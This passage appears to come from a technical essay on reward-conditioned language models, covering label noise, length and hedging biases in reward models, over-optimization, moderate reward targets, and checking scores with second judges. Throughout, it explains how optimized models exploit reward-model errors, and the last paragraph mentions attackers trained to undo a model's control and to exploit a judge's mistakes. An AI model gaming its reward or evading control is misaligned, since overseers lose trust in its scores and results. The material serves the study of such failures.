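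$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid L = c] = \mu + \lambda(c - \mu), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average quality and $\lambda$ is the share of the label variance that comes from quality. The best straight-line prediction of $q$ from $L$ has slope $\operatorname{Cov}(q,L)/\operatorname{Var}(L)$. An independent error adds nothing to the covariance, which is therefore just $\operatorname{Var}(q)$, and that makes the slope $\lambda$.

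If quality has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the error has a variance of 0.5, then $\lambda$ is two thirds and answers labelled 3 have an average quality of 2. They scored 3 partly because they were good and partly because the reward model overrated them. Their quality has a standard deviation of 0.58, so only about 4% of them have a quality of at least 3.

A language model that had learned its data perfectly would write answers like these under a command of 3. The reward model would score them at 3, for a slope of 1. A second judge with independent errors would score them at 2 on average, for a slope of 0.67. The second judge's errors would add scatter but would not flatten the line further. If the language model also compresses the range of rewards, the two slopes multiply, so a model with a slope of 0.4 on the reward model's scale would have a slope of about 0.27 on the second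 judge's scale.

This assumes that the two judges make unrelated errors. If part of the first judge's error, $s$, also appears in the second judge's scores, the second judge sees a slope of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q) + \operatorname{Var}(s)}{\operatorname{Var}(q) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

In the example, if the two judges shared 0.4 of the 0.5 in error variance, the slope would be 0.93. Tracking would look nearly perfect, even though quality still rose by only two thirds of a point for each point commanded. A second judge trained on the same data as the first may therefore add little.

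The formula also depends on the shape of the errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove it for normally distributed errors and, approximately, for small bounded ones. In both cases a higher score always means higher expected quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers keeping only answers that score above a threshold and raising that threshold without limit. Expected quality keeps rising if very large errors are rare enough. If the errors are heavy-tailed, very large ones are more common, so answers pass a high threshold because of error and the gain in quality disappears.

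A hypothetical scorer shows how this can happen at ordinary commands. Its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on 99% of answers and 5 on the other 1%, so their total variance is still about 0.5. The table gives the expected quality of a perfect model's answers.

| Command | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Mostly small errors, 1% large | 0.80 | 1.58 | 2.25 | 1.69 | 0.31 |

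Up to a command of 3, the scorer with occasional large errors is the better guide to quality. At a command of 5, it has badly misjudged nearly all the answers that reach that score. These errors aren't heavy-tailed in the strict sense of the theorem, but they have a similar effect over this range. Self-scoring would give a slope of 1 in both rows.

### Length, hedging and style

Many of a reward model's errors follow a pattern across answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for such errors, including the leader on a standard benchmark. For school mathematics questions, they generated wrong answers, correct answers of similar length, and correct answers padded to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias would rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded.

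None of the five did. The oldest was no better than chance at ranking the shorter correct answers above the wrong ones, but it usually ranked the padded correct answers above them. Several newer models, trained on data meant to remove the preference for length, made the opposite error and ranked more short wrong answers above long correct ones. A command for a high score could therefore produce longer or shorter answers, depending on the reward model.

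Hedging lowered scores too. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, and among wrong answers, all five tended to give higher scores to those stated without hedging. Scores also depended on how closely the writing resembled that of particular language models. Fein and colleagues greatly reduced the length and hedging biases by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activity, with no significant loss of accuracy. This fix did not work well for style sensitivity or sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user.

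Such biases can pass into the trained model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that training on GPT-4o's choice of the better answer in each pair produced answers about 200 characters longer than training on a simple rule that favoured the larger model's answer. The paper suggests GPT-4o's preference for longer answers as the likely cause. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) deliberately put gender bias into preference labels. Standard reward models largely reproduced the bias, but rewards built from separately scored criteria passed much less of it to the trained model. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's scores can pass its traits to a trained model.

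None of these experiments used commanded rewards, but reward-conditioned training passes on the reward model's biases even more directly. If answers labelled 2 tend to be longer and more confident than answers labelled 0, the language model learns to associate length and confidence with a reward of 2. Testers can check for this by reporting the average length and the share of hedged answers at each commanded reward. In *HelpSteer2*, length and human ratings of helpfulness correlated at only 0.08, so a steep rise in length with the commanded reward would be a warning sign.

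### Why extreme targets are the least trustworthy

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the regime in which a higher score from the reward model means a lower true reward. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 by letting a large reward model stand in for human judgment. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models. They then pushed a language model towards high scores from a smaller reward model, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of up to 60,000 answers. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For picking the best answer, it followed

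$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's ordinary ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced the damage.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't produce such a fall, as the formula for noisy labels shows. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, for which its scores no longer track quality. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep raising the score after extra length has stopped helping.

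Commanding a high reward can select answers as strictly as maximizing reward does, even though it doesn't maximize anything. In the earlier example of 100,000 normally distributed labels, 44 round to 3.0, so a perfect model commanded to score 3.0 writes only the kind of answer found in one in 2,300 examples. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues suggest the right experiment, which is to condition a model such as the Decision Transformer on each score and record the gold score it achieves. For a reward-conditioned language model, that would mean drawing the tracking curve twice, once with each scorer.

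*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example that shows why the second curve could turn downward.

| Answer | Share of ordinary answers | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model scores the better of the two common answers higher, so it looks sound in everyday use. But a language model would write the best of the three answers when commanded to score 0.62 and the worst when commanded to score 0.64.

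### Aiming at the score of a human answer

If the highest scores are the least reliable, a developer could aim lower on purpose. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, take the target from a human answer $y_d$ to the same prompt. Their method, Reward Calibration from Demonstration, trains by reinforcement learning on

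$$R_{\text{CfD}}(x,y) = -\big(R(x,y) - R(x,y_d)\big)^2$$

An answer that scores above the human one is penalized as much as one that scores equally far below it. The prompt's arbitrary offset also cancels, because both scores are for the same prompt. However, the language model never sees the target in its input, so a user can't ask for a different reward level afterwards.

In the first experiment, Llama 2 7B continued Wikipedia articles, and the reward measured how probable the text was under a frozen language model. Maximizing this reward produced text that was more probable than the human original but unnatural and repetitive. When the target was the human text's score, the average reward came within 1% of the human level, and the naturalness rating rose from 0.20 for the untrained model to 0.32.

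The second experiment used a sentiment classifier to reward positive film reviews. When the model maximized this reward without restraint, it scored nearly the highest possible reward, but naturalness fell almost to zero. Training towards the scores of human reviews matched the distribution of those scores and gave better results than the starting model or plain fine-tuning. A carefully tuned drift penalty could also match the distribution, but small changes in the penalty drastically changed the model's behaviour.

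Llama 70B rated the text's naturalness and had no part in the reward, so this evaluation does not rely on the reward model. But Llama 70B belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the text and may share some of its tendencies. With that caveat, the experiments show that a moderate target can prevent the collapse that maximizing the reward causes.

Errors in the middle of the reward model's scale still matter when the targets are moderate. *Chasing the Tail* shows that when training maximizes a flawed score, errors among the highest-scoring answers cause most of the harm, because the optimizer gives those answers the most weight. A perfect reward-conditioned model given a middling command writes only answers with middling scores, so its results depend on how accurate those scores are. If the reward model gives fluent nonsense a 0.5, a command of 0.5 will sometimes produce fluent nonsense.

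*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates the danger with a numerical example of five possible answers whose average true reward is 0.31. When the reward model overrated two rare bad answers, a tightly restricted optimizer raised the true reward to 0.60. When the largest error instead fell on a bad answer that was already common, the same kind of optimizer needed only a small budget to reach a score of 0.87, and the true reward dropped to 0.04. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that giving a poor answer a mediocre score can slow ordinary reinforcement learning, because training stalls near that answer.

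Moderate targets thus protect well against rare, large errors at the top of the scale. They protect much less against common errors, such as a bias towards length or confidence, which can affect answers at every level.

### Bringing in other judges

The simplest way to avoid this circularity is to generate one set of answers across all the commands and score it with two judges. Robertson and colleagues come close to this design. They altered a Gemma model's internal activity at 39 combinations of strength and position for each of 20 concepts, and included a prompted version for comparison. All three of their judges scored the same answers, so any difference in scores came from the judges. The average scores for each setting correlated at 0.82 to 0.94 between judges, even though the judges' overall averages differed by up to 19 points. For 9 of the 20 concepts, all three judges rated the same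 setting best.

Those correlations come from averages of at least 100 answers, and averaging hides most disagreement about single answers. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), two judges measured almost the same average improvement, 15.25% and 15.42%, but agreed on only 73% of the individual comparisons that neither called a tie. *MetaSteer* (2026) also finds that three judges agree more on ranking than on absolute scores. A second judge is therefore most useful for checking whether scores rise with the command, and needs some preparation before it can check how much they rise.

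A developer can prepare by scoring a sample of the original dataset with both judges, including as many high-scoring answers as possible. The second judge's average score at each label then serves as a reference line. In the example with noisy labels, dataset answers labelled 3 would average 2 from the second judge. If the language model's own answers that score 3 also average 2, the gap is just noise in the labels. If they average 1.2, the language model is producing answers that the first judge overrates more than usual. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a related check, which compares the reward-score ranking of a fixed pool of answers with their true quality. Someone has to establish that quality first, but a developer could run the check before any training.

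Human raters are the natural choice for this, though they are noisy too. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) cites a study in which five people each scored 30 texts. The correlation was 0.57 among the people and 0.58 between the people and an automatic judge. If raters' errors are independent, the average scores of two panels would correlate at about 0.80 with three raters per panel and 0.87 with five. Asking raters a simpler question also helps. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) sorts answers into under-steered, successful and over-steered. On 600 samples, its automatic labels had an agreement score of 0.83 with people's labels, where 1 is perfect. The labels "too low", "about right" and "too high" would suit commanded rewards in the same way, provided that raters first saw examples of each level.

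Tasks with checkable answers avoid the noise in raters' judgments, because the tester can compare the share of correct answers at each command. This can't confirm that a command of 2 produces answers twice as far above average as a command of 1, but if the share stays the same across commands, the command is changing something other than correctness. The reward-model benchmark PPE includes correctness data for mathematics, science and coding questions, which would help build the reference line.

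Repeated scoring can estimate the noise without a second judge. A reward model usually gives the same text the same score every time, so the tester has to vary something that shouldn't affect the score. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) holds a robot's recorded behaviour fixed, rewords the description of its goal and measures how much the score changes. With text, the tester would keep the answer fixed and reword the prompt. If the labels have a variance of 1 and rewording alone produces a variance of 0.1, then $\lambda$ is at most 0.9. It could be much lower, because rewording the prompt wouldn't reveal a bias towards length.

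When a good judge is too expensive to use in training, a developer can reserve it for the final results. Castillo and colleagues did this when they trained attackers to write text that would undo their model's control. Training each attacker required scoring about 3,200 replies, so they fine-tuned a small local judge on roughly 60,000 ratings from a stronger one, GPT-5.6 Luna. On 800 new texts, the two judges' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.875. They used the local judge only in training, and every number in the paper comes from the stronger judge. An attacker that merely exploited the local judge's mistakes would have gained nothing in the reported results. This protection is only partial, because the local judge learned from the stronger one's ratings and any bias it copied would affect both.
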